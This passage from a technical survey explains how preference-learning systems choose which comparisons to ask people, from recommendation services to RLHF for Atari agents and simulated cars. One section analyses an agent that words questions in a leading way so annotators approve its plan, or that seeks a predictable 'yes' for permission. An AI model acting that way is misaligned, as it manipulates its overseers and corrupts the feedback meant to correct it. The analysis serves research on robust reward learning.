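The question "B or R?" from the same example shows how the replacement works. R is the reference output worth 0.3, which the developer can't give to anyone. If the annotator picks B, the developer gives B, and if the annotator picks R, the developer gives A. The replacement pair is so A and B, and its EUS of 0.72 equals the value of asking "B or R?". Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the service never needs a hypothetical option to ask the best question, which is useful because decision scientists often criticise questions about products that don't exist.

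### When the options are not the decisions

The proof assumes that the service can deliver whatever the user picks. Suppose the developer adds an expert-written output H to the example. H is certain to be worth 0.95 but is too expensive to give to users. The pair A and H has an EUS of 0.95, the highest of any pair. Asking an annotator to compare them has no value, because the annotator always picks H and the developer still gives users A. A developer who chooses questions by searching for the highest EUS therefore has to leave out outputs like H.

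The service must also be free to ask about any option it might recommend, since the replacement pair in the second step has to be a permitted question. If it can ask about only certain pairs, EUS may rank them wrongly. In another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with five options, the pair of options 3 and 5 has the lowest EUS of all ten pairs, 0.507, but its VOI is 0.123, almost equal to the maximum of 0.124. The pair of options 2 and 4 has a higher EUS, 0.567, but a lower VOI, 0.108. The theorem shows only that the pair with the highest EUS is a best question among all pairs, so a developer can't rely on it when using EUS to choose from a fixed pool or to pick the top hundred pairs at once.

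### Finding the pair without checking them all

Computing even one average per pair is too much computation for a large catalogue. A faster method builds the set one option at a time. The service starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then adds the one that raises the EUS the most. For a pair, this takes one pass through the catalogue for each option.

This *greedy* method works well because EUS is *submodular*, which means that an option adds no more to a set than to any of its subsets. With an error-free user, a new option helps by the amount it exceeds the best option already in the set, and enlarging the set never makes that best option worse. For any submodular function that never falls when an option is added, a classic result guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 75% of the maximum for pairs, with the guarantee falling towards 63% for very large sets.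 In the laptop example, greedy selection starts with a compromise model and ends with an EUS of 0.8 out of a possible 1.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to total expected utility, not to the gain from asking. In the example with A, B and C, 75% of the maximum is 0.54, less than the 0.6 the developer gets by giving A without asking anything.

Greedy pairs always include the option that currently looks best, so if answers are error-free, their VOI is positive whenever another option might be better. Boutilier's example with the ring of outcomes, in which every question had a VOI of zero, depends on asking about single outcomes. If the system could instead ask the user to compare the safe decision with a risky one, the answer could change its choice. Myopic selection would then find a first question with positive VOI, although it can still undervalue questions that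 make later ones more useful.

Viappiani and Boutilier also turned the replacement step of their proof into a search method, *query iteration*. It starts with any pair, replaces each option with the best recommendation if the user were to pick that option, and repeats until the pair stops changing. With error-free answers, no step can make the pair worse. The method can get stuck if both answers lead to the same recommendation, because the pair then contains the same option twice. They avoid this by starting with the current best option and a second option that beats it under a utility function drawn at random from the service's beliefs.

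### Mistakes are common where they are cheap

The theorem still holds in one form if the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is. The best set of *at most* a given size is then still the best question of at most that size. Such a set can contain a single option, which amounts to not asking. With an annotator who is right 80% of the time, the pair A and B has an EUS of 0.648, which is the 0.6 from giving A plus the VOI of 0.048 calculated earlier. At 60% accuracy, the pair's EUS falls to 0.576, so A alone is the best set and the developer should not ask.

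In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the gap between the options, and the theorem is only approximately true. Let γ be the number that multiplies the difference in utility inside the logistic function, so that a higher γ means more consistent answers. If two options differ by z, the user picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)) and loses z by doing so. The average loss is

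z / (1 + e^(γz))

As z grows, each mistake loses more utility, but mistakes become very rare. The average loss peaks at 0.279/γ when z = 1.279/γ, where the user is wrong about 22% of the time. The pair with the highest error-free EUS falls short of the best question by at most this peak loss.

The bound's usefulness depends on γ. If γ is 10, the shortfall in the A/B/C example is at most 0.028, while "A or B?" has a VOI of about 0.11. If γ is 1, the bound is 0.279, more than twice the value of perfect information, so it guarantees nothing. In the example with five options and γ = 1, the pair that would be best with error-free answers has a VOI of 0.010, while the best question has a VOI of 0.020. The absolute difference is tiny, but a developer who pays for each answer would get half the value for the same money.

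### Simulated flat-hunters

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users with randomly drawn utility functions, using a small artificial database, a list of 187 student flats and the 506 items in the Boston housing dataset. After each answer they measured the regret of the system's current recommendation.

When each question compared two flats and the answers were error-free, greedy selection did almost as well as an exact search for the highest EUS, and both found the user's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions. Query iteration did slightly worse. With three flats per question and logistic noise in the answers, greedy selection needed five questions at γ = 20 and about 12 at γ = 5. It ignored the noise when choosing questions, and Viappiani and Boutilier found no benefit from accounting for it.

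The average times to choose a pair, in seconds, show how much the approximations save:

| Options in the database | Exact search for the highest EUS | Greedy selection | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 187 | 2.55 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 506 | 41.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The system represented its beliefs with 50,000 sampled utility functions, which it had to redraw every four to eight questions. Redrawing them took 30 to 60 seconds and was now slower than choosing the question.

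On the Boston data with γ = 5, greedy selection settled on a suboptimal item in a few runs and stopped improving, while query iteration did quite well. The tests favoured the method, since in the error-free runs the system started with the exact distribution the users were drawn from. They show that EUS finds good recommendations in few questions. They compared it with random questions and with showing the options of highest expected utility, but not with choosing by information gain, so they don't show how much it improves on that rule.

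### Millions of items, and robots

Online catalogues can contain millions of items, too many to search between questions even with a greedy method. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe each item by numerical attributes and let those attributes vary continuously, as if every combination were for sale. The VOI of a question then changes smoothly with the attributes, so the software that trains neural networks can improve the question by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the attributes in small steps that increase the VOI. At the end, the system replaces each imaginary item with the nearest real one. The real pair may be a worse question than the imaginary one, so Vendrov and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the search close to real items.

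Vendrov and colleagues' method calculates VOI itself, so it can also evaluate questions about items the system can't recommend. They use this for *partial comparisons*, which mention only a few attributes, because it is impractical for a voice assistant to read out two full product descriptions. They reported recommendations about as good as those from the best methods that search through actual items.

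The search is harder with robots because the options are policies. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert can't write down a reward or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can tell which of two behaviours is better. The robot demonstrates a new policy, the expert compares it with the best demonstration so far, and the robot uses the answer to choose the next policy. One member of the pair is always the current best, so APRIL searches only for the new policy that gives the pair the highest EUS, as in the second step of greedy selection.

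APRIL describes a demonstration by the share of time the robot spends in each of a set of situations, which it identifies by grouping similar sensor and motor readings. It assumes that the expert's utility is a weighted sum of those shares. An earlier version of the method used a single best estimate of the weights, which gave zero weight to any situation the robot had not yet encountered, so the robot had no reason to expect anything good there. EUS averages over all the weights that fit the expert's answers, including those that give a new situation a positive weight.

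Akrour and colleagues could not calculate EUS exactly. A policy may be a neural network with thousands of parameters, and a small change in them can produce completely different behaviour, so the robot can't work backwards from a promising behaviour to the parameters that would produce it. They used an approximation and tested it on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment. In both, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent policy. They stated that an accurate model of the expert's preferences was only a means to a competent policy, which is also the priority in VOI.

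### The expected utility of the best option

Engineers use *Bayesian optimisation* to find the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a chemical process. They keep a probabilistic model of how good each setting is and use it to choose the next test. In the preferential version, a person compares settings instead of measuring them. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, brought the expected maximum into this field as an *acquisition function*, the score by which an active learner ranks possible queries. They named it the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended it to questions with any number q of options. They proved that maximising EUBO gives a question with the highest myopic VOI if answers are error-free, and for logistic noise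 they derived a bound with the same constant as Viappiani and Boutilier's.

If beliefs are Gaussian and both options in a pair have the same expected utility m, the pair's EUBO, or expected maximum utility, is about m + 0.4s, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. Two promising options with m = 0.6 and s = 0.2 score 0.68, while two poor ones with m = 0.3 and s = 0.5 score 0.50. A learner that ranked pairs only by its uncertainty about the difference would ask about the poor ones.

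The most popular alternative was *expected improvement*, which comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It counts how much the best option in the question might exceed the current best, and treats shortfalls as zero. With A as the current best, "A or B?" and "B or C?" both have an expected improvement of 0.12, because the only possible gain in either is that B is worth 0.9. But "B or C?" has a VOI of 0. Measuring B directly would reveal its value whatever else was tested, but comparing it with C reveals only which of the two is better. Astudillo and colleagues proved that a learner using expected improvement can keep the same positive regret forever, because it never compares new options with a current best whose value it already knows. With qEUBO, regret after n questions falls to zero faster than 1/n, given a finite number of options, two options per question and some technical conditions.

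Astudillo and colleagues compared the methods on six problems, including car design, preferences over 100 kinds of sushi, and adjusting an animation until it looks like fire. After a random start, each method chose 150 questions. When each question offered two options, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except car design. One of the methods it beat selects questions by how much information they give about which option is best, which is closer to the decision than information about the whole utility function. That method also took 13 to 25 seconds per question, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO. A computer supplied the answers even in the realistic problems. For the animation, the researchers collected 100 human comparisons, fitted a model to them and used the model in place of a person.

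Four options per question reduced regret faster than two, especially for qEUBO. But this comparison is by number of questions, and a person needs longer to look at four animations than at two.

Lin and colleagues had applied the score to a problem where its main condition is hard to meet. In their setting, a person compares the results of experiments, such as website tests that measure several things at once. Waiting for real results would waste the person's time, so the system makes up hypothetical ones. Some combinations of results may be impossible, and nobody knows in advance which. When the system used EUBO to choose from every combination within the known limits, it asked too many questions about results that no design could produce, and its estimate of the best design became less accurate as it asked more. The attractive but unavailable output H has the same effect.

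To fix this, Lin and colleagues draw a new plausible version of how designs lead to results for each question, consistent with the experiments so far, and ask only about results that are possible in that version. With simulated people who chose the worse option 10% of the time, EUBO with this restriction did at least as well as every alternative on all the main test problems. A method based on information gain came close with the same restriction. In these tests, the restriction made a large difference to EUBO, while using EUBO instead of information gain made only a small difference.

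## Atari games and simulated robots, where disagreement stood in for value

A recommendation service looking for the best flat already has every option on its list, but when people teach a simulated robot to run, the options are policies that nobody has trained yet. Finding the best policy for a single reward function can take a computer a day. Researchers who trained neural networks this way needed a score for choosing queries that took much less computation than VOI. A common choice was how much several reward models disagreed about the answer.

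Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this score to teach agents, programs that learn by trial and error, to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents did not receive the true reward, such as the points in a game, and instead learned what counted as good behaviour from people's comparisons.

### Comparing clips of one to two seconds

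While the agent practised, a program cut pairs of short clips from its behaviour and showed them to an annotator. The annotator picked the clip in which better things happened, called it a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The program discarded the pairs the annotator couldn't judge. The reward model kept retraining on the answers, and the agent kept learning to maximise the reward the model predicted.

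The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's score equal to the sum of its predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how obvious the difference is. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice between 5% and 95%.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
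| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Comparisons made before training began | 25% of the total | 500 |

Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games were harder, though the agent learned a good deal in most of them. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward function, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

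### Three reward models and their variance

Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs using an *ensemble* of three reward models. They trained each model on its own random sample of the comparisons collected so far, so the models' predictions agreed where the data were plentiful and could differ where they were thin. For every query they needed, the researchers drew ten candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each model predicted the probability that the annotator would prefer the first clip in a pair, and the researchers selected the pairs with the highest variance across these predictions.

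If the three predictions are 10%, 50% and 90%, their variance is 0.107, but if all three are 50%, it is zero. The average is 50% in both cases, so a learner that used only the average would treat the answers as equally uncertain. Variance separates what the reward models haven't learned from what is unpredictable about the annotator. If all three models have learned that two clips are equally good, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one, and another answer will teach the models very little.

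Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, as in APRIL, but left this to future work.

### From an uncertain answer to a better policy

To calculate the myopic VOI of one pair of clips, Christiano and colleagues would have had to retrain the reward model and train a new policy for each possible answer, then compare those policies with the one they would train without asking. Their own figures show why they didn't attempt this. Training an agent on one Atari game took about a day and $25 of computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is 0.7 cents per answer. Valuing one query would take two training runs, one for each answer, and cost $50, about 7,000 times the price of asking the question. Valuing ten candidates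 for each of 5,500 queries would take 110,000 runs and cost $2.75 million. Continuing from the current policy instead of starting again could save a lot, but the effect of one answer among thousands would still be too small to distinguish from the random differences between runs.

Disagreement requires none of these runs because it measures only how uncertain the reward models are about the answer. An uncertain answer is worth having if it changes the reward model and the new reward model leads to a policy that is better by enough to cover the cost. Disagreement gives no information about the policy or the cost.

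Suppose a robot is learning to run, and the candidate pair shows it lying on its back in two different positions. The three reward models may disagree completely about which position is better. But if they all score running far above both, the robot will learn to run whichever one the annotator picks, so the VOI is zero. Similarly, in the example with three outputs, the question "C or R?" provided a full bit of information but had no value, because the information was about an output that could not win.

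The ensemble can also miss a valuable question. If all three models give the same high score to something the annotator would hate, their variance is zero and the program won't select it for comparison. A VOI calculation based on the same three models would miss it too, because none of them scores the behaviour as bad.

Christiano and colleagues fixed the number of queries in advance, so it didn't depend on the queries' value either. They also fixed a schedule that made queries less frequent over time. For the simulated robots, the query rate halved over the first two million time steps.

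### Disagreement against random choice

To test choosing pairs by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with pairs chosen at random. A program answered the queries from the true reward, with 700 answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. They plotted learning curves for every task, averaging five runs for the robots and three for the games. In some tasks, the agent performed worse with pairs chosen by disagreement than with random pairs. They don't name those tasks in the text or explain the result, and with so few runs per curve, some of the differences could be due to chance.

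Later comparisons also gave mixed results. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to random selection for nine Atari games because choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement had not improved on it and had slowed updates to the reward model. They instead started the agent off with demonstrations from a human player, which typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

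Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, found that selecting pairs by disagreement or by the entropy of a single model's prediction clearly beat random selection over ten runs on a simulated four-legged robot. Selecting pairs to cover as many different kinds of clip as possible did not. When the simulated annotator could declare ties, the uncertain pairs produced more ties than the random ones, but the robot still learned to walk better from them.

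The benefit of selecting comparisons by disagreement may depend on how many comparisons the reward models have already been trained on. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), where the clips came from a fixed dataset, this method beat random selection on a running task whether the models started with 25, 50 or 100 random comparisons. The advantage was largest at 50, probably because 25 comparisons are too few for the ensemble's disagreement to be very informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection.

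Disagreement nevertheless became a common default. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in all its experiments, based on Lee and colleagues' comparison.

### Why the questions had to continue during training

The timing of the queries had a more obvious effect than the choice of pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on comparisons collected only at the beginning, before the agent had learned anything. The Atari agents in this test had almost as many comparisons as usual, 5,000 instead of 5,500, but performed poorly. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them. It then played rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

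An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and few points won. The reward model learned only part of what makes play good. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no annotator had judged, and there it maximised predicted rewards that no data supported.

A query's value therefore changes as the agent learns. A comparison of two ways to win a point is worth little while the agent can't return the ball, because no policy it is about to learn will win points in either way. The comparison becomes useful once the agent can keep a rally going. Taking candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour partly accounts for this change without calculating any query's value.

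Christiano and colleagues came closest to weighing a comparison's value against the annotator's time when they chose the length of the clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison, but less per frame. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved little time. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

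### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016) includes a penalty for each query in the agent's objective. After each action, the agent can choose to see the reward it has just earned; it does not compare clips. It earns the reward whether or not it looks, and it aims to maximise total reward minus a fixed penalty c for each look.

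The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. The agent chooses one of K arms in each of n rounds, and each arm pays out at random around its own unknown average. The agent tries to minimise its expected regret:

Regret = E[ Σ (μ\* − R_t + c × Q_t) ]

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent looks in that round and 0 otherwise. Each look adds c to the regret, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better choices later.

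The best plan is to look for some number of rounds and then stop for good. An agent that skips a look knows no more in the next round and has one fewer round to use what it might learn, so looking can only be worth less than before.

Finding the right moment to stop is the hard part. If each arm either succeeds or fails, solving the problem exactly requires considering every possible record of successes and failures on every arm. With K arms and n rounds, the number of records grows in proportion to n^(2K), which is roughly 10^48 for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

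Valuing one observation at a time is easy to calculate but usually gives the wrong answer. A single payout rarely changes which arm looks best, so its myopic value is close to zero and the agent stops exploring too early. Boutilier had to construct a ring of outcomes to show that questions with no individual value can be valuable together, but this is normal in a bandit.

The cost also makes the problem harder in the long run. In an ordinary bandit, an agent loses little reward while telling two nearly equal arms apart, because the worse arm is almost as good. When each look has a cost c, the agent incurs the full c every time it looks, however close the arms are. In the worst case, regret over n rounds grows as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds.

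Krueger and colleagues proposed the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best one, and multiplies that number by c, the cost of each look. It keeps looking only if the result is less than the expected regret of settling on the current best arm, times an adjustable constant. For example, if catching up would take eight looks, c is 2 and the constant is 1, the agent keeps looking if the expected regret is above 16.

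This expected regret is the most that any further information could be worth, according to Raiffa and Schlaifer's bound. The rule compares that maximum with the cost of enough answers to change the decision, which avoids the mistake of assessing each answer alone. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, the rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more reliable across the two costs. Some of the other methods ignored the cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

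### States that every policy visits

Krueger and colleagues then considered agents whose actions affect which states come next. They point out that some states are unavoidable. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being in that position adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. The agent may be completely uncertain about this reward, but learning it can't change what the agent should do.

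They tested this idea in a small environment, a corridor that forks at the end. Only the two states after the fork are worth asking about. An agent that asked wherever it was most uncertain would waste queries all along the corridor.

One method estimated the value of a look by comparing the best policy for an agent that knew the reward in question with the best policy for an agent that didn't, across environments drawn from the agent's beliefs. It multiplied the average difference per episode (a complete attempt at the task) by the number of episodes left, then divided by c to get the number of looks. If knowing a reward would add 0.01 per episode, with 4,096 episodes left and c at 10, the agent would look about four times. A variant assumed the agent already knew every other reward. The rival method simulated whole training runs to choose a single number of looks to use for every state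 and action.

The VOI methods did better in the forked corridor because they didn't ask about the unavoidable states. The simulation method did better in a plain ten-state chain and on a four-by-four grid. The VOI agents earned more reward there, but the cost of their many questions outweighed the gain. They also asked relatively few questions in the early episodes, when answers would have been useful for longest. Krueger and colleagues traced this to the agents' VOI estimates, which used a single sampled environment at a time and often missed the cases where the reward mattered. In the chain, when questions had a high cost, never asking did remarkably well.

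The researchers warned that these experiments were not a rigorous evaluation. But the experiments do show that choosing comparisons by a rough estimate of VOI can work worse than using a simpler rule, even in a world with ten states where the agent knows how its actions lead from one state to the next. The Atari agents had millions of possible screens and did not know how their actions led from one to the next.

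### Can an agent choose questions that suit it?

An agent that chooses its own questions might choose questions whose likely answers suit it. For example, if it can predict that people will approve of a plan when the question is worded a certain way, it could use that wording and treat the approval as support for the plan.

The usual reply is that VOI gives the agent no reason to do this. If the agent can already predict the answer, hearing it will hardly change its beliefs, so the question is worth almost nothing. The agent also can't expect a question to make it more confident of a particular conclusion, because its updated probability, averaged over the possible answers, must equal its current one. In the earlier example, where output B is good with probability 0.4 and the annotator is right 80% of the time, a vote for B raises this probability and a vote for A lowers it to 0.14, but the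 average is still 0.4.

This argument assumes that the agent understands the annotator. Suppose there is also a leading version of "A or B?", which makes the annotator pick B 90% of the time whether B is good or bad. The answer then contains no information, and switching from A to B loses 0.12 on average. The result depends on what the agent believes about the annotator:

| Wording and the agent's beliefs | VOI the agent calculates | Actual average gain |
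|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, correct beliefs | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Leading wording, correct beliefs | 0 | 0 |
| Leading wording, which the agent believes is neutral | 0.048 | −0.108 |
| Leading wording, where the agent predicts the 90% but still treats the answer as 80% accurate | 0.098 | −0.108 |

If the agent's beliefs are correct, the reply holds and the agent gains nothing by asking the leading question. If the agent doesn't know that wording matters, it sees no difference between the two versions, so it has no motive to manipulate the annotator, but the leading version still misleads the agent.

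In the last row, the agent uses one model to predict the answer and another to interpret it. It expects a vote for B with probability 0.9, and expects each such vote to raise the value of its decision by 0.109. The leading question now looks twice as valuable as the neutral one because its answer is so easy to predict. On average, the agent expects its probability that B is good to rise from 0.4 to 0.67, which the laws of probability forbid. To prevent this, a developer has to make the agent predict and interpret answers with the same model. That removes the incentive to ask leading questions, although a single model can still be wrong, as in the third row.

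Confidence in a false belief causes a different problem. If the agent is 99% sure that B is good, an error-free answer to "A or B?" has a VOI of only 0.004, so the agent won't ask if the VOI must be at least 0.012. If B is actually bad, that answer would have saved 0.4. Because the agent skips questions whose answers it thinks it can predict, it doesn't discover when those predictions are wrong.

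The reply also fails if the agent needs the answer for something other than information. If the developer's rule is that the agent may act once a person has said yes, the agent needs that yes even if it is predictable, so the answer's value of information is irrelevant.

Reward models in deep reinforcement learning rely on simple assumptions about the annotator. Christiano and colleagues assumed the same 10% chance of a random answer for every pair, so if a clip fooled most annotators in the same way, their answers would count as evidence that the behaviour was good. When Lee and colleagues made a simulated annotator give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the two leading methods often performed poorly, even though the mistakes were random.

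### Asking about what the policy does now

By 2025, researchers were trying to choose comparisons that would help improve the policy as well as reduce uncertainty about the reward. In *DUO* (AAAI 2025), Feng, Jiang and colleagues argued that many methods waste queries on old behaviour. The agent improves by adjusting how it acts in the situations it currently reaches, so a more accurate reward for other situations doesn't help with the next adjustment.

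To select queries, DUO first prioritises recorded behaviour that the current policy would be likely to repeat, and cuts it into pairs of clips. It discards any pair for which all the reward models predict a preference for the same clip, then ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. Finally, it groups similar pairs and queries one from each group to avoid collecting the same information twice.

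In five runs on each of seven simulated robotics tasks, DUO matched or beat five other methods on all but one task, where it finished slightly behind a method that also favours recent behaviour. On a door-opening task, it took about 2,760 queries to reach a level that the others needed almost their whole budget to reach. Feng and colleagues also asked one person to teach a four-legged robot to stand up and wave a hind leg. After 150 answers, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the robot trained with an older method could barely stand. The difference is large, but it comes from one person, who already knew the task, teaching one behaviour.

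Relevance to the current policy is still only a substitute for value, because a question about something the agent never does can be the most valuable one if the answer reveals a much better way to behave. A single agent can settle on mediocre behaviour and then ask only about variations of it, so *PB²* (2025) trains a population of different policies. In its experiments, ensembles of reward models quickly lost their diversity, which left less disagreement to guide the choice of questions. The varied policies produced pairs that were easier to tell apart, and made learning more robust when the simulated annotator was inconsistent.

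*SENIOR* (2025) also selects pairs that people can compare easily because the robot's movements clearly differ between the clips. People should make fewer mistakes on these pairs, which raises the value of an answer as long as the difference matters for the policy.

*OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, comes closer to value of information by choosing queries that help identify the best policy. Queries chosen for information about the reward function may refine rewards that don't affect which policy is best. *OPRIDE* measures the remaining uncertainty by the largest disagreement between plausible estimates of how good the policies are. This would exclude the question about two ways of lying on one's back, but the method still doesn't compare the gain from a query with its cost.

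Choosing queries for information can also come with guarantees about the policy. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect pairs in batches, which lets several annotators work at once, and select the informative ones using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. They prove limits on the agent's regret, assuming the agent can solve the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for any given reward.

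How much this selection helps is uncertain. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a test on a simulated running robot in which the learner either took pairs at random or picked the most uncertain ones from a pool ten times as large, the same ratio Christiano and colleagues used. Picking uncertain pairs brought only a modest gain. With a fixed number of queries, the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered significantly more. But longer clips take longer to watch, so a developer who pays annotators by the hour would have to compare the gain per minute instead of per query.

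## Simulated driving, where learning the reward and choosing the behaviour differ

Training an Atari agent took so much computation that researchers could not easily check whether a more accurate reward model led to better play. A small simulation of a car on a three-lane road needs much less computation for this check, because its reward has only four parameters and a computer can quickly find a good way to drive for any setting of them. Several groups have tested query methods on this simulation or variants of it. Some of these methods aim to learn the reward's parameters, and others to find the best way to drive.

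### Four weights and another car

The learner steers, accelerates and brakes a car that shares the road with one other vehicle. Sadigh and colleagues used this simulation for preference queries in 2017. The annotator compares two short drives, or *trajectories*.

Four numbers, called *features*, describe each drive: how well the car's heading follows the road, how well it stays in its lane, its speed, and its distance from the other vehicle. Each is an average over the whole drive. The reward is a weighted sum:

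R = w₁ × heading + w₂ × lane-keeping + w₃ × speed + w₄ × distance

The features are the same for every passenger but the weights differ, so learning a passenger's reward means learning four weights. Because there are so few, the learner can represent its beliefs as a large sample of plausible weight vectors and update those beliefs with Bayes' rule after each answer.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change how the drives rank. Researchers therefore judge the learned weights by their direction, using the cosine of the angle between them and the true weights. This *alignment* is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

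In most of these experiments the annotator is a program with weights drawn at random, so the true weights are known. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, point out that some of these simulated annotators are irrational. For example, a negative weight on heading rewards the car for not following the road.

### A score that two identical drives maximise

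Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by *volume removal*. Each possible set of weights is a point in space, and an error-free answer rules out the points that would have produced the other answer. The learner asks the question that removes the most volume on average. When annotators make mistakes, an answer only makes some points less plausible, and the volume removed is the total plausibility lost.

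Let p be the learner's probability that the annotator will pick the first drive, averaged over all the plausible weights. With probability p the annotator does pick it, which removes a share 1 − p of the volume, and with probability 1 − p the annotator picks the other drive, which removes a share p. The expected volume removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 50%. A good question can have a p of 50% because half the plausible weights favour each drive, but p is also 50% when the two drives are identical and the annotator has to guess. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with identical drives always gets the highest possible score, although its answer reveals nothing.

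Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's success in practice to a weakness of the software that searched for queries. The software tended to settle on local maxima, which were often more informative than the global maximum.

Even when the drives differ, they may be too similar for a person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move its arm, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second because the answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell those two speeds apart.

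### Subtracting the annotator's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. For a query Q with answer y and weights w, they write it as

I(w; y | Q) = H(y | Q) − E[H(y | w, Q)]

where H is Shannon's entropy in bits and the average runs over the plausible weights. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the annotator would be, on average, if their weights were known. The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the annotator finds obvious.

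For example, suppose half the plausible weights give the first drive a 90% chance of being preferred, and the other half give it 10%. The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit and the annotator's is 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. For two identical drives both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Volume removal gives both queries the same score of 0.5. (Ensemble disagreement, the score used for the Atari agents, also separates them, with variance in place of entropy.)

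In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trace information gain to Lindley's 1956 work on Bayesian experimental design and MacKay's 1992 work on choosing training data. Houlsby and colleagues applied it to preference learning in 2011 under the name *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD. To compute the reduction in uncertainty about the weights directly, the learner would have to update its beliefs for each possible answer to each candidate query. With the form above, it only needs the predicted probability of each answer under each sampled weight vector.

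Information gain improves on volume removal because it accounts for the annotator's mistakes, which also reduce an answer's VOI. But it still measures Shannon's kind of information, which Howard thought inadequate for decisions. It counts one bit about a weight the same whether or not that weight affects how the car should drive.

### When to stop, in bits

Bıyık and colleagues also give each query a cost c(Q), subtract it from the information gain, and stop when no query's gain exceeds its cost. This resembles net value, except that the value of a bit varies with the decision it would inform.

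Their experiment did not establish how much to penalise each query either. They used a penalty that was lower for queries in which the drives differ mainly in one feature. They set its overall level with 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop at about the point where alignment stopped rising. When they tested the rule on another 100 users, it stopped close to the best moment, but they had chosen the penalty to make that happen.

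The paper includes a proof that stopping is optimal exactly when the best difference is negative. The proof considers series of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an interview in which the next question depends on the last answer. Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions and three possible questions:

- Question 1 separates the first two reward functions from the last two. It provides 1 bit and costs 1.05.
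- Question 2 reveals whether the first reward function is the true one. It provides 0.81 bits and costs 0.85.
- Question 3 does the same for the third reward function, at the same cost.

Each question's cost exceeds the information it provides on its own, so the rule stops immediately. But if the learner asks question 1 and then whichever of the other two is still relevant, it identifies the reward function every time, gaining 2 bits at a total cost of 1.90. Boutilier's objection to myopic rules therefore also applies to information gain when the learner can adapt its questions.

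### Questions that people found easier

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on the driving task and three other simulations: an abstract dynamical system, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching around obstacles. They drew 100 random weight vectors and chose each query from 500,000 random pairs. Alignment rose faster with information gain in all four simulations. The simulated annotators also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early queries. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because two identical drives no longer achieved the highest score, but information gain still performed better.

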